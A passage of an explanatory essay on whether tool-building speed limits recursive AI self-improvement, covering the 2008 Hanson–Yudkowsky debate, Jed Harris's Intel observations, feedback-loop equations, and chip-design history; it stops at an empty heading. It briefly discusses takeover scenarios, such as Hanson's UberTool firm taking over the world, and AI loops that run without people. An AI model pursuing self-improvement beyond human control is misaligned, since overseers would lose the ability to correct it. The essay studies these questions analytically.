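# Does the speed at which people build tools limit recursive self-improvement in AI?

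## The argument and the 2008 exchange it came from

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones. How fast this could happen depends partly on the tools research needs, such as programs that simulate a design, instruments that measure it and software that analyzes the measurements. When researchers can't answer a question with the tools they have, someone has to build a better tool, test it, find out what is wrong with it and try again. In 2008 Jed Harris, a former Intel engineer, wrote that the speed at which people could do this often limited progress in chipmaking. If the same is true of research in general, would it also limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, or would the limit disappear once AI systems build the tools?

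### Terms

A tool here is software or an instrument that someone uses for research or engineering, such as a simulator, a data-analysis program, a measuring set-up or a suite of automatic tests. A round is one pass through building a tool, testing it and revising it in light of the result. A round can take a minute, as when a researcher fixes a plotting script, or years, as with a new kind of measuring instrument.

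An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal in steps. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. The model itself only turns input into output, so it needs a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, to give it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold is also a tool, so an agent that rewrites its own scaffold is already improving one of its tools. Experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory spends on testing research ideas, rather than on training finished models or serving them to customers. An agent might write a new test in minutes and then wait days for the computers to run it.

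Tools are only one route by which AI could help improve AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the wider issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". These returns depend on how much extra thinking a developer gets from investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and how much better a mind that thinking can then design. The argument about tools concerns one part of this return, the delay between having an idea for better research equipment and having equipment that works.

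### A guess about Intel

Harris made his remark during a longer dispute. In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began to debate in blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began by describing how one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first in improving the second. Such aid can run in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools may improve together unusually fast. Hanson thought these bursts usually ended quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that were large and sustained enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

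Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like, and he had skilled people working on them for years. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's inventions did too little to speed up invention itself.

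The remaining case was the computer industry itself, where the feedback loop looked much tighter because engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. One participant, Tim Tyler, argued that Moore's law was therefore a case of self-improvement already under way. (Moore's law is the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a steady pace, though Yudkowsky used the name loosely for the whole family of such trends.) In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered with a thought experiment. He asked how much development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers of the sort available in 1998, ten years earlier. He then asked how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed none of the technical knowledge inside.

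Yudkowsky expected very little change in either case, perhaps a doubling every seventeen or nineteen months instead of every eighteen. He thought it would be very wrong to predict that the old machines would slow Intel to its 1998 pace, or that the new ones would bring a doubling every 1.8 months. Engineers had computers on their desks, but he doubted that the speed or price of computing limited their research, and he supposed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing clusters. He thought engineers who merely use computers were in a much weaker feedback loop than simulated engineers running on them would be. He said that he did not work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him.

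The first objection came from a commenter who thought that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would string many slow machines together, pay somewhat more for computing and carry on at nearly the same rate. But he conceded that old computers might be a real problem if Intel's engineers were simulating the physics of possible new chip technologies rather than the logic of a design.

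### What Harris reported

They were simulating the physics. Harris had spent two years in Intel's process engineering area, which works on how to manufacture chips, and had run its AI lab. He wrote that more computing power did lead to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion, and gave two examples.

The first concerned the speed of a chip. A signal has to pass through a chain of components before the chip's clock ticks again, so the slowest chains, called critical paths, limit how fast the clock can tick. To find these paths and check that a proposed fix works, engineers need physically accurate simulations. All such simulations simplify, and the simplifications sometimes fail, so designers leave a safety margin, which can be smaller when the simulation is better. Computing power usually limited the quality of a simulation, although a good enough grasp of the physics could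 sometimes make up for a lack of it. Engineers also had to run new simulations for each generation of chips, because when they shrank a design, the physical effects did not shrink in proportion and the critical paths moved in ways they could not entirely predict.

Harris's second example, which he called "more exotic", was a colleague's method for watching a chip in operation with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface, and the charges moving in a working chip alter the beam, so the image shows what the circuit is doing. The colleague had to do a good deal of programming to make the scanning, the imaging and the control of the chip work together. He wrote much of the code in Lisp, a programming language long popular with AI researchers. He used the finished tool to trace serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

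Harris concluded from these cases that better chips and manufacturing typically depended on new ways of modelling, analysing and collecting data, and that the limit was often "how quickly humans can try out and evolve computer mediated tools".

The two examples involve different shortages, and Harris did not distinguish between them. In the first, engineers know what they want to simulate but lack the computing power to do it well. In the second, the computers are adequate, but an inventive person has to build a missing instrument. Only this second example, the electron microscope, clearly supports the remark about how quickly humans can develop tools. However, Harris also said that less efficient software that people could modify more easily had paid "big dividends" at Intel. Intel made this trade even though it was also short of computing power, and the trade makes sense mainly where ease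 of revision is scarcer than machine speed.

Intel could not have solved the problem just by buying more computers, either. Yudkowsky's cluster of slow machines would have needed software that divides one calculation among many processors. Harris explained that such programs were hard to write and much harder to change than programs for a single processor. Few people could do the work, and a company could not easily find or train more of them. Buying the cluster to relieve the shortage of computing power would therefore have made the shortage of tool-builders worse.

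Yudkowsky asked how large the overall effect would be, and Harris replied with a long, tentative estimate for chip design. Yudkowsky conceded the factual point: "I had no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations". The speed of single processors had stopped rising, and chipmakers were putting several processors on each chip, so he asked whether Moore's law should slow down if Intel relied on fast single processors.

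Harris expected Intel to manage for the next ten years or so, because programmers had gradually learned to spread well-understood simulations over many processors. He expected trouble from changes that broke the basic assumptions of the existing software, such as a radically new way to simulate a chip. His account of how programmers learned to use many processors is perhaps better evidence for a human limit than either of his original examples. The relevant experiments needed little computing power, and Intel had been building machines with large numbers of processors since the mid-1980s, yet the ideas accumulated slowly, out of a very broad community. Harris attributed the improvement to human thought with little help from computers, which is close to what Hanson had said about Engelbart.

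Harris had seen the work from inside, while Yudkowsky was an outsider who presented his figures of seventeen and nineteen months as guesses. Harris is therefore the better witness on whether computing power and tools mattered to Intel's progress. But he wrote that he did not really know how much difference they made, only that he thought the specific claim was wrong. His examples also came from one company and one industry.

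Two other objections concerned the thought experiment more than Intel. Tyler thought that swapping only the computers inside one company left out their indirect effects. Intel's chips might do little for its own engineers directly, but they also helped the people elsewhere who wrote the software and built the equipment that Intel then bought. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had drawn no clear line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. By then, Yudkowsky had restated his question as whether giving Intel far more or far less computing power would change its rate of progress greatly or only a little. That is a question about quantities, which someone could in principle measure.

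### From chips to AI

Harris was writing about chips, and he did not present his remark as an argument about AI. To make it into one takes an extra step, which is easier to see with the parts laid out:

1. Progress in a technical field often depends on new tools for modelling, measuring and analysing.
2. People seldom get such a tool right at the first attempt, so they build, test and revise it over many rounds.
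3. The time that these rounds take often sets the pace of the whole field.
4. AI research is a field of this kind, and an AI system that improves AI would have to build and revise tools too.

The conclusion would be that the speed of building and revising tools limits recursive self-improvement. Harris vouched for the claims about tools and rounds in chipmaking, though he qualified them with "often." Applying them to AI goes beyond what he wrote. He said that the limit was how quickly *humans* can develop tools, and whether his observation applies to a system with no humans in it depends on why the rounds took so long.

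Perhaps rounds are slow for anyone, because people have to run a new simulator to learn whether it works and try a new manufacturing step on real silicon. Harris's critical paths fit this explanation fairly well, since an engineer who thought ten times faster would still have had to wait for the same computer. He also said that process development takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which extra computing power would not speed up. If this explanation is right, the limit is general, and an AI system that revises its own tools would face it just as Intel did.

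Rounds may instead be slow because of people, who write and debug code slowly and rarely have the skills that the hardest tools require. The electron microscope and the long apprenticeship in programming many processors fit this account better. If it is right, Harris's remark becomes a reason to expect fast self-improvement, because a system that does people's part more quickly would remove that limit.

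Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong argued along these lines in 2010, in reply to the claim that computers had been helping to design computers for decades without any explosion. One of them pointed out that a process with several steps can go no faster than its slowest step, and that at Intel the slowest step was probably still the one that ran on unimproved human brains. As long as people have to understand each advance before the next can begin, progress stays tied to a human timescale. If that step no longer depends on people, nothing guarantees that another bottleneck will keep progress slow.

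Suppose a year of progress in chips takes one month of computer time and eleven months of human work. An AI system that did the human work instantly would make a year's progress in a month, a twelvefold gain, but it could go no faster until someone, or the system itself, found a way to shorten the computing. If the computing took eleven months and the human work one, the same system would save only one month. Both accounts of the limit can therefore be true of the same process, and the speedup depends on how the time in each round is divided between people and everything else.

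In the 2010 discussion, the defender of steady progress replied that some bottleneck would always lie outside the part being improved, if only because information has to come from the real world. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish where the bottleneck is. An opponent answered that an AI could far surpass people before reaching it, since people don't gather observations as fast as physics allows or draw every conclusion their data supports.

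Harris himself seems to have thought the human limit was temporary. In another comment he described teams of people and computers as "good tools for improving themselves", and he expected the computers to take over more and more of the work until people were no longer needed. He thought progress would speed up along the way, then level off as the systems ran into limits of their own that nobody could yet identify. He saw no reason to think they would improve themselves to anything like omnipotence.

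Researchers can measure much of this. They can time each round of AI work and record how much of that time goes to people, computers and the physical world. They can have an AI agent build or revise a tool, see whether the tool works without human repair, and check whether a better tool makes the next one quicker to build. They can also find out whether AI laboratories are short of tools at all, or whether experiment compute runs out sooner. It is much harder to establish what would slow the process once people have left it altogether. Researchers can observe that only in loops that people have already left, and the easiest of those to study are narrow, such as an agent that revises its own scaffold against a fixed set of tests.

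## What makes a feedback loop sustained and strong

An AI agent that rewrites its own scaffold has improved itself, but that may not help it make the next improvement. If better tools hardly speed up work on even better ones, building tools faster won't cause an intelligence explosion, whoever builds them. Yudkowsky called a feedback loop "sustained strong recursion" if its gains repeatedly and substantially raise the rate of further gains. Many loops fall short of that, and he used a story about money to explain how.

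### The man with one bond

*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He then buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year in interest. He believes this is recursion, because he has used his earnings to raise the rate at which he earns. But he spends the interest too, so his yearly earnings don't keep growing, and his total earnings after t years have only gone from 100,000t to 100,500t.

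Suppose he instead buys a $100 bond every year, so that the amount he invests doesn't depend on how much he has. Yudkowsky tests for this dependence by imagining that the investor unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he still buys only one $100 bond a year, he will spend the windfall and his long-run earnings won't change. But if he invests half of any money he finds, he will earn more in every later year and put some of that into more bonds. Yudkowsky grants that someone who invests only 0.1% of his earnings has a real, sustained feedback loop, but calls it extremely weak. If that person's only earnings were 5% interest on his bonds, his holdings would take almost 14,000 years to double.

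In the last version of the story the man starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the coupons. His holdings, y, then grow each year by 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of whatever they have reached:

dy/dt = 0.04y, so y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t)

Here dy/dt is the rate at which y changes over time, and e is a constant equal to about 2.718. The holdings double roughly every seventeen years and reach about $739,000 after fifty years. If he had spent every coupon, he would still have $100,000.

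### When progress sets its own speed

Yudkowsky generalized the story by starting with a process without feedback, y = F(t), where the rule F gives the amount achieved, y, from the time spent working, t. To "add a recursion", he rewrote this as dy/dt = F(y). The same rule now gives the speed of progress from the amount already achieved.

Whether the feedback loop is sustained and strong then depends on the shape of F. The table shows four simple cases, in which C is a constant set by the starting point.

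| Rule F | Without feedback | With feedback | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | y = 1 | y = t | Twice as long |
| Square root | y = √t | y = t²/4 | About 1.4 times as long |
| Proportional | y = t | y = e^t | The same |
| Square | y = t² | y = 1/(C − t) | Half as long |

If F is constant, past achievements don't speed up the process, so it continues at a fixed rate. If F is zero, it stops. Yudkowsky said a loop could be stuck this way for a billion years. If F is the square root of y, or any other function that rises less than in proportion to y, the process speeds up, but each doubling of y still takes longer than the last. For example, going from 100 to 200 takes longer than going from 50 to 100.

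Feedback can speed up a process even when returns are less than proportional, though Yudkowsky also told Hanson that it would make the process slower. In the square-root case, after 100 units of time the process without feedback has reached 10 and the one with feedback has reached 2,500. Such a loop can be well worth having, even though it falls further and further behind an exponential one.

The same case counts against a bolder claim Yudkowsky made elsewhere in the debate, that a loop with feedback would either flatline or blow up because only an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns would steer it between the two. Every rule between constant and proportional gives growth that continues indefinitely without exploding. A commenter, Phil Goetz, thought Yudkowsky's intuition was convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. He argued that someone who keeps studying a single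 subject, such as how to make chips faster, needs exponentially more resources to keep producing results at the same rate. Yudkowsky asked what could counteract growth in an AI, apart from diminishing returns of a sort that history had already nearly ruled out. He suggested that bureaucracy slows human economies but would not slow an AI. Neither had data on how quickly returns diminish when the subject is AI itself, and the shape of F depends on that.

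### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's main example replaces money with computing speed. Suppose Intel's engineers are uploads, human minds copied into software, and they run on the chips they design. The rest of humanity runs on the same chips, so customers and investors speed up too, and everyone has robotic hands and senses fast enough to keep up. Yudkowsky said this was unrealistic. He also didn't find it very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter, but the loop it creates is simple enough to solve.

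Yudkowsky wrote the speed of computers, s, in the ordinary world as an exponential function of time, s = R(t) = e^t, where R stands for research. Human brains have always run at about the same speed, so a calendar year has always been a year of thinking. We therefore can't tell from the historical record which of the two matters for progress in chips. Yudkowsky found it more plausible that progress depends on how long researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building than on how much calendar time passes.

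If he is right, the uploads' progress depends on their subjective time, the time that they themselves experience. Let y be the total subjective time that has passed. It passes at the speed of the chips, so:

dy/dt = s = R(y) = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, or:

y = −ln(C − t)

As the date t approaches C, the quantity in brackets shrinks toward zero and y grows without limit, so the researchers would live through an infinite amount of time before a fixed calendar date.

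The same result is easier to see in steps. If chip speed doubles after every eighteen months of research, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they do the next eighteen months of work in nine months, the next in four and a half, and so on. The total never exceeds thirty-six months, however many doublings there are. If chip speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the limit is about twenty-six months.

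Yudkowsky did not think this could happen, because known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time. R has to stop being exponential at some point, and he worked through what a pause would do. Suppose chips would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030 in a world of ordinary humans, until progress resumed after a hard-won breakthrough. For the uploads, R is flat for ten subjective years, and their speed stays constant. But if they already run sixty-four times as fast as people, those ten years take only about eight calendar weeks.

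This holds only if everything the breakthrough needs has sped up along with the researchers. If they have to wait for a chemical reaction, it takes as long as before but seems sixty-four times as long to them. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by assuming the uploads have fast robots, though he allowed for a version in which sensors and manipulators are the scarcest resource. In that case, one replaces R with a curve for how quickly they improve and solves the equation again.

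### Pushing on the loop

To check that the uploads' loop is strong, Yudkowsky used the same method as in the $10,000 example, which I'll call a perturbation test. The test is to suddenly supply a much better or much worse version of whatever the loop is supposed to build up, leave everything else alone, and see how much the rate of progress changes.

If the uploads received chips from six doublings in the future, but none of the knowledge that went into them, their chips would be 2^6, or sixty-four, times as fast. The uploads might notice only that the planets moved more slowly across the sky, but an outside observer would see progress run sixty-four times as fast.

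Yudkowsky posed the same test for humans when he asked about giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018. At eighteen months per doubling, ten years is nearly seven doublings, so the new machines would be about a hundred times as powerful. Yudkowsky guessed, in effect, that the engineers would progress only about 6% faster, whereas a 64-fold boost to the uploads produces a 64-fold response. Harris disputed the guess, but it illustrates how much feedback loops can differ in strength.

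He thought the result would also help explain Moore's law. If Intel's progress depends heavily on its computers, the feedback might be the main reason chips have improved exponentially. If it depends on them only slightly, something else must explain the growth. Perhaps each doubling of computing power is worth about the same to customers, so Intel spends just enough to deliver a certain multiple each generation.

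One weakness of the test is that a single push measures how strong a loop is at that moment but gives little evidence of whether it will stay strong. A laboratory might gain a great deal from tools ten times as good as its own and very little from a further tenfold improvement. Showing that the loop is sustained would therefore require another push from the higher level.

The result also depends on what the tester supplies. Yudkowsky's sealed boxes presumably contain none of the simulation software of 2018. If Harris was right about the human limit, the boxes would leave that limit in place, and the loop could look weak even though better tools would have helped enormously. A different test, supplying the finished simulators and instruments of 2018, might produce a much larger result.

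### Tools that improve tools

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had started with an example closer to Harris's concern. In the first of their collected posts, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reading a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, it plans to do so and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

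Optimizing compilers show how a plan like this can stop producing gains after one round. An optimizing compiler translates a program written by people into instructions that a machine can run, and makes the translated program faster. Programmers can write one in the language it compiles and run it on itself. The new copy runs faster, but it makes the same changes to any program as the old copy did, so compiling it a second time gains nothing. Yudkowsky compared this one-time gain to buying a single bond.

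Yudkowsky did notice an exception, in which the compiler never has time to try every possible improvement, so a faster copy tries more of them. If the first copy is 20% faster than the original, the next might be 24% faster, the one after that 24.8%, and the series levels off at 25%. Each gain produces another only a fifth as large. Yudkowsky called this ratio k, by analogy with nuclear reactors, where k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

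A loop that dies out may still be useful. With k at 0.2, the compiler's total gain is 1.25 times its first gain. With k at 0.9, the loop would still die out, but the total gain would be ten times the first.

Hanson's nearest real example of UberTool was Engelbart, who set out his program in a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, as Hanson acknowledged, but he did expect tools for thinking to improve quickly once people used them to build better ones. When Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, explained why this hadn't happened, he doubted that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. This reverses the perturbation test of Yudkowsky's sealed boxes, which would give Intel the machines without the ideas, because Engelbart would get only the ideas. Hanson expected little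 from the ideas alone, since they would not bring with them the many small insights of a large community.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work was "not recursive enough" for two reasons. One was that the tools helped with only a small part of the work. Being able to cut and paste text is a great improvement on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the time that writers lose to the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. Computer tools would likewise do little to speed up the invention of new ones if the hard part was the thinking.

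The other reason was that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up that progress by just 0.5%. The feedback loop is weaker because a private improvement doesn't help the thousands of outsiders the team relies on, who are part of Hanson's large community of builders and users.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's numbers were too low. He questioned whether modern computer tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than they were in the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was the part of the gain that people could reinvest in making still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. Both were guessing, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

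Both of Yudkowsky's reasons concern human limits. Engelbart's tools could not improve their users' minds, and his team could not supply all the human labor that the outside world's software and hardware required. Yudkowsky said the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of that work. On his account, then, the slow human step kept k low. But k would not necessarily rise above 1 as soon as machines took over, since the compiler needs no human help to recompile itself and still gets only one useful gain.

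### Hanson's objections

Hanson did not think that Yudkowsky's equations settled much, partly because factors that help each other grow need not make growth accelerate. Better roads may help farmers sell more food, and the extra income may pay for better roads, while the whole economy keeps growing at its usual rate. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback alone was not enough. He said most AIs would not suddenly take off either, because feeding a process back into itself does nothing when its output is flat.

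Hanson also accused Yudkowsky of changing the definition of recursion. In the equations, adding a recursion means changing the form of a growth law, and a law either has that form or doesn't, so Hanson argued that it made no sense to say Engelbart was not recursive *enough*. In Yudkowsky's discussion of Intel, Hanson saw no differential equations, only the older idea of one thing helping another to grow. Yudkowsky answered that recursion described how one version of a system differed from another, rather than being simply true or false of a system, and that he had asked about Intel to find out which version it was.

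Hanson was right about the shift, since the equations describe the form of a feedback loop and the test measures its degree. But the two are more compatible than he allowed. The equation relates a process's speed to what it has achieved so far, and a perturbation test measures that relationship at a single point. Enough tests at different points would trace out the curve. Engelbart was not recursive enough in the sense that his achievements did too little to speed up further progress.

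His remaining complaint was that the model of the uploads was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest growth models include, such as the number of researchers and the amount spent on equipment. Yudkowsky had already conceded some of this in the post. Cheaper computing would allow more researchers as well as faster ones, and someone would be bound to try making the uploads more intelligent. Both would speed up the loop. But a commenter who liked the post pointed out that chip factories are enormously expensive, so faster design work would help Intel only to a point. The equations show how steeply progress could rise if every part of the process sped up together, but they give no evidence that this would happen.

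Later writers have tried to estimate the number that Hanson found missing. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as current data suggest to sustain itself, let alone run away. This roughly means that k is well below 1. Naam, a futurist, still expects very rapid progress in AI, and he said that he could be wrong and the field needed better data.

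Some evidence of acceleration appeared within weeks of Naam's claim that there was no sign of it. The essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses his argument alongside a November report from the evaluation group METR, which found that progress at the AI developer Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. This finding weakens Naam's claim but doesn't directly contradict his estimate, because even a large gain from AI may not lead to further gains. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much of that gain went into producing the next one.

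### Has civilization been doing this all along?

Tim Tyler objected that Intel's chips also help the company through the rest of the economy. He concluded more broadly that the chips are part of a "self-improving ecosystem", human civilization, in which each generation of culture and machinery helps to produce the next. He argued that steady technological progress was itself the evidence for such a loop. He imagined a woman who photographs an intelligence test with her phone, sends it to hired test-solvers abroad and gets a ridiculously high score. Tyler thought it was a mistake to look only at her brain, which is no better than her ancestors'.

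Another commenter took a similar view, saying that Engelbart had pretty much succeeded. The computers, networks and search engines that people now use are the tools he had in mind, though it took all of civilization to build them. Nobody could design the next high-end chip without the current ones.

Yudkowsky accepted that humanity was growing explosively compared with the rest of the living world. He asked whether a single AI could grow explosively compared with humanity. He also thought the earlier feedback loops lacked an important connection, because people had improved their knowledge, institutions and machines but not the basic design of their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would supply that connection.

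Both descriptions can be accurate, because Tyler and Yudkowsky drew the boundary of the loop in different places. If the boundary is around one company, most of the benefits go elsewhere and most of the inputs come from outside, so the loop looks weak. If the boundary is around civilization, the benefits and inputs all stay inside, but so do billions of people who think and learn at a human pace. If Tyler was right, the human limit has been part of the loop from the beginning. The two sides were close to agreeing about what would happen when humans drop out. A commenter who argued along the same lines as Tyler under another of Yudkowsky's posts expected a dramatic change, because the loop could then run closer to full speed.

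Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raised the same question about present-day AI by asking what the "self" in the phrase refers to. He compared a completely closed system to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where the sound circulates until it turns into noise. AI agents today usually run as many copies of the same trained model, and he argued that a loop of this kind needs varied input from somewhere to keep improving. The microphone is only an analogy, and he did not think that supplying the variety was impossible. But if the loop is shortened so that an AI system no longer waits for people, the system also loses any corrections and new ideas they were providing and has to find a substitute for them.

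### Iron makes iron

In a November 2026 essay called *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, proposed another way to divide these loops. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railroads carried the materials for building more railroads. Ball considers this the normal pattern in the history of technology, and one of the most powerful. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, since they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design their children's brains.

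Yudkowsky calls a feedback loop strong if a gain now greatly increases the rate of later gains, while Ball calls one strong if the technology does the work without people directing it. A loop can therefore be strong in one sense and weak in the other.

If each AI system designed its successor without help, but the improvements were small and kept shrinking, Ball would call the process strong recursion, while by Yudkowsky's standard it would soon stall. If people in a laboratory chose every project and approved every result, but each new model halved the time they needed to produce the next, Ball would call that weak recursion. By Yudkowsky's standard it would be strong for as long as the halving continued. Ball allows that weak recursion could make AI progress faster in the coming year or so than anything seen so far.

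He drew the distinction partly for policy reasons. He supports keeping people in control of AI development, and argues that fear of an uncontrolled AI should not lead governments to ban the ordinary use of AI in building better AI. Ball stressed that he was giving his own views, but his employer would lose a lot from such a ban. His categories are more useful for judging who is in control than for judging speed. Weak recursion includes both a process in which human work takes an hour of each month and one in which it takes most of the month, but removing people would greatly speed up only the second.

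Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, combines the two ideas in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He would say recursive self-improvement has clearly begun when humans are less and less involved, progress is speeding up in a way that should lead to further acceleration, and he expects this to continue through what would previously have been many years of progress. The last condition is close to Yudkowsky's "sustained" and is the hardest to check in advance. An AI laboratory can record how much work its people still do and how much faster its latest model arrived than the one before, but it can't yet measure whether the next gain will be as large.

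## Chip design, the case the argument was built on

Engineers have designed new computers on older ones for decades, and we can check what Harris and Yudkowsky said about Intel against what has happened since 2008. More recently, AI has taken over some of the design work. Where it has saved time, people were probably what had slowed the work down.

### From idea to working chip

| Step | What happens | What it mostly waits on |
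|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip should do, which parts it needs and how they connect | People |
| Logic description | They write code that specifies what each part does at every tick of the clock | People |
| Simulation and verification | They run this code on test programs and track down errors | People and computing power |
| Physical layout | Software turns the code into circuits, places them on the chip and routes the wires | Computing power, with people adjusting the settings |
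| Fabrication | A factory makes the chip | Physical work |
| Testing | Engineers run the finished chips and look for faults | Physical work and people |

The code in the second step is called RTL, and sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Engineers may have to return to earlier steps. If the layout is too slow, for example, they have to change the logic, which undoes finished work and may add bugs.

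The speed of verification depends on both people and computers. People work out what to test and why a test failed, and computers run the tests. In April 2026, Siemens (2026) announced that its equipment had run trillions of clock cycles of an unbuilt Nvidia design within days. A three-gigahertz chip runs a trillion cycles in less than six minutes. Layout is also slow to compute. Rob Knoth of Cadence, which sells design software, said in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that some tools take days or weeks to return a result.

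Fabrication adds a delay that designers can do little about. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by the research group Forethought of how AI might speed up its own development, estimates that producing a stock of new chips takes many months. Improving the manufacturing process, which Harris's department at Intel worked on, is a separate job with its own experiments.

### Harris's estimates

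When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Harris answered in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined that Intel always had computers from ten years in the future, instead of receiving them once. He was moderately sure that design cycles would shorten almost in proportion to the increase in computing power. He thought they would run hundreds of times faster with the same designers and the same tolerance for bugs.

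He was more cautious about manufacturing. He thought better computers would probably help engineers shrink the parts of a chip sooner, but he had never designed a manufacturing process. Because the work takes so many physical experiments, he assumed that extra computing power would have no effect on it.

Under that assumption, chips would not improve at the same faster pace as design, because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip and Intel would gain little from redesigning much the same chip hundreds of times. Harris guessed that engineers would use the faster experiments to try more radical designs. Only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state on any clock tick, so new designs could make more of them work at once. He also suggested chips that compute with probabilities. If Intel had only ten-year-old computers, it would have to be extremely conservative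 and release new designs much more slowly.

The estimated speedup of hundreds of times is hard to accept for a whole design cycle. If a two-year cycle became a hundred times faster, it would take about a week, and the designers would have to do all their thinking and coding in that week. That could only happen if people had previously spent about 99% of the cycle waiting for computers. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Harris's remark that the limit was often how quickly people could try out tools. It is more plausible if computing can replace human effort, for instance if a program tries ten thousand versions of a circuit so that an engineer doesn't have to work out which is best. Harris didn't estimate how much human effort could be replaced this way.

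His one piece of evidence was that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. He thought the extra complexity had used up the extra computing power. But cycles may also have stayed the same length because companies plan releases on a fixed schedule and put into each chip whatever they can finish in time, or because they hired more engineers. One commenter asked Harris how much of Moore's law came from the growing number of researchers, and got no answer.

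### After clock speeds stalled

Harris's forecast about Moore's law can be checked against later chips. He expected Intel to manage for about ten years without faster single processors, because programmers could already split a well-structured calculation across dozens of processors, and often hundreds, with almost no loss of efficiency.

The exceptions were changes to a simulator's basic assumptions. Suppose a simulator treats each wire on a chip as independent of its neighbors. Programmers can then give each processor its own group of wires. But if the wires on the next generation of chips are so close together that they disturb one another, the processors have to exchange results constantly, and programmers may need to rewrite most of the code. Such changes were rare enough that Harris couldn't list any examples, and he thought the extra difficulty of revising parallel software was slowly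 shrinking.

Another commenter thought Harris's account had to predict either that Moore's law would fail because parallel software was too hard to write, or that progress would speed up because Intel could buy as many processors as it liked. Moore's law would continue as before only if parallel software improved at exactly the right rate, which the commenter found implausible.

Yet that is roughly what happened. In November 2008, Intel released the Core i7-965, which ran at 3.2 gigahertz and had 731 million transistors on 263 square millimeters. Twelve years later, Apple released the M1, which also ran at 3.2 gigahertz but had 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimeters. That is nearly fifty times the density, or a doubling about every 26 months. The comparison is crude, because the two chips do different jobs and the M1 does more per clock cycle. Density has grown more slowly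 since then, but for the decade or so that Harris had in mind, transistors kept shrinking while clock speeds hardly changed.

Intel's 10-nanometer process reached volume production in 2019, years behind schedule, while TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the M1, kept advancing. Intel's problems were mainly in manufacturing, where Harris had been least willing to predict that faster computers would help.

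None of this settles whether simulation tools were a bottleneck, because companies can keep up a steady pace despite a bottleneck by spending more, and they did spend more. Designing a leading-edge chip cost tens of millions of dollars in the late 2000s, by industry estimates, and costs hundreds of millions today, according to Krishna and colleagues.

### More researchers for each doubling

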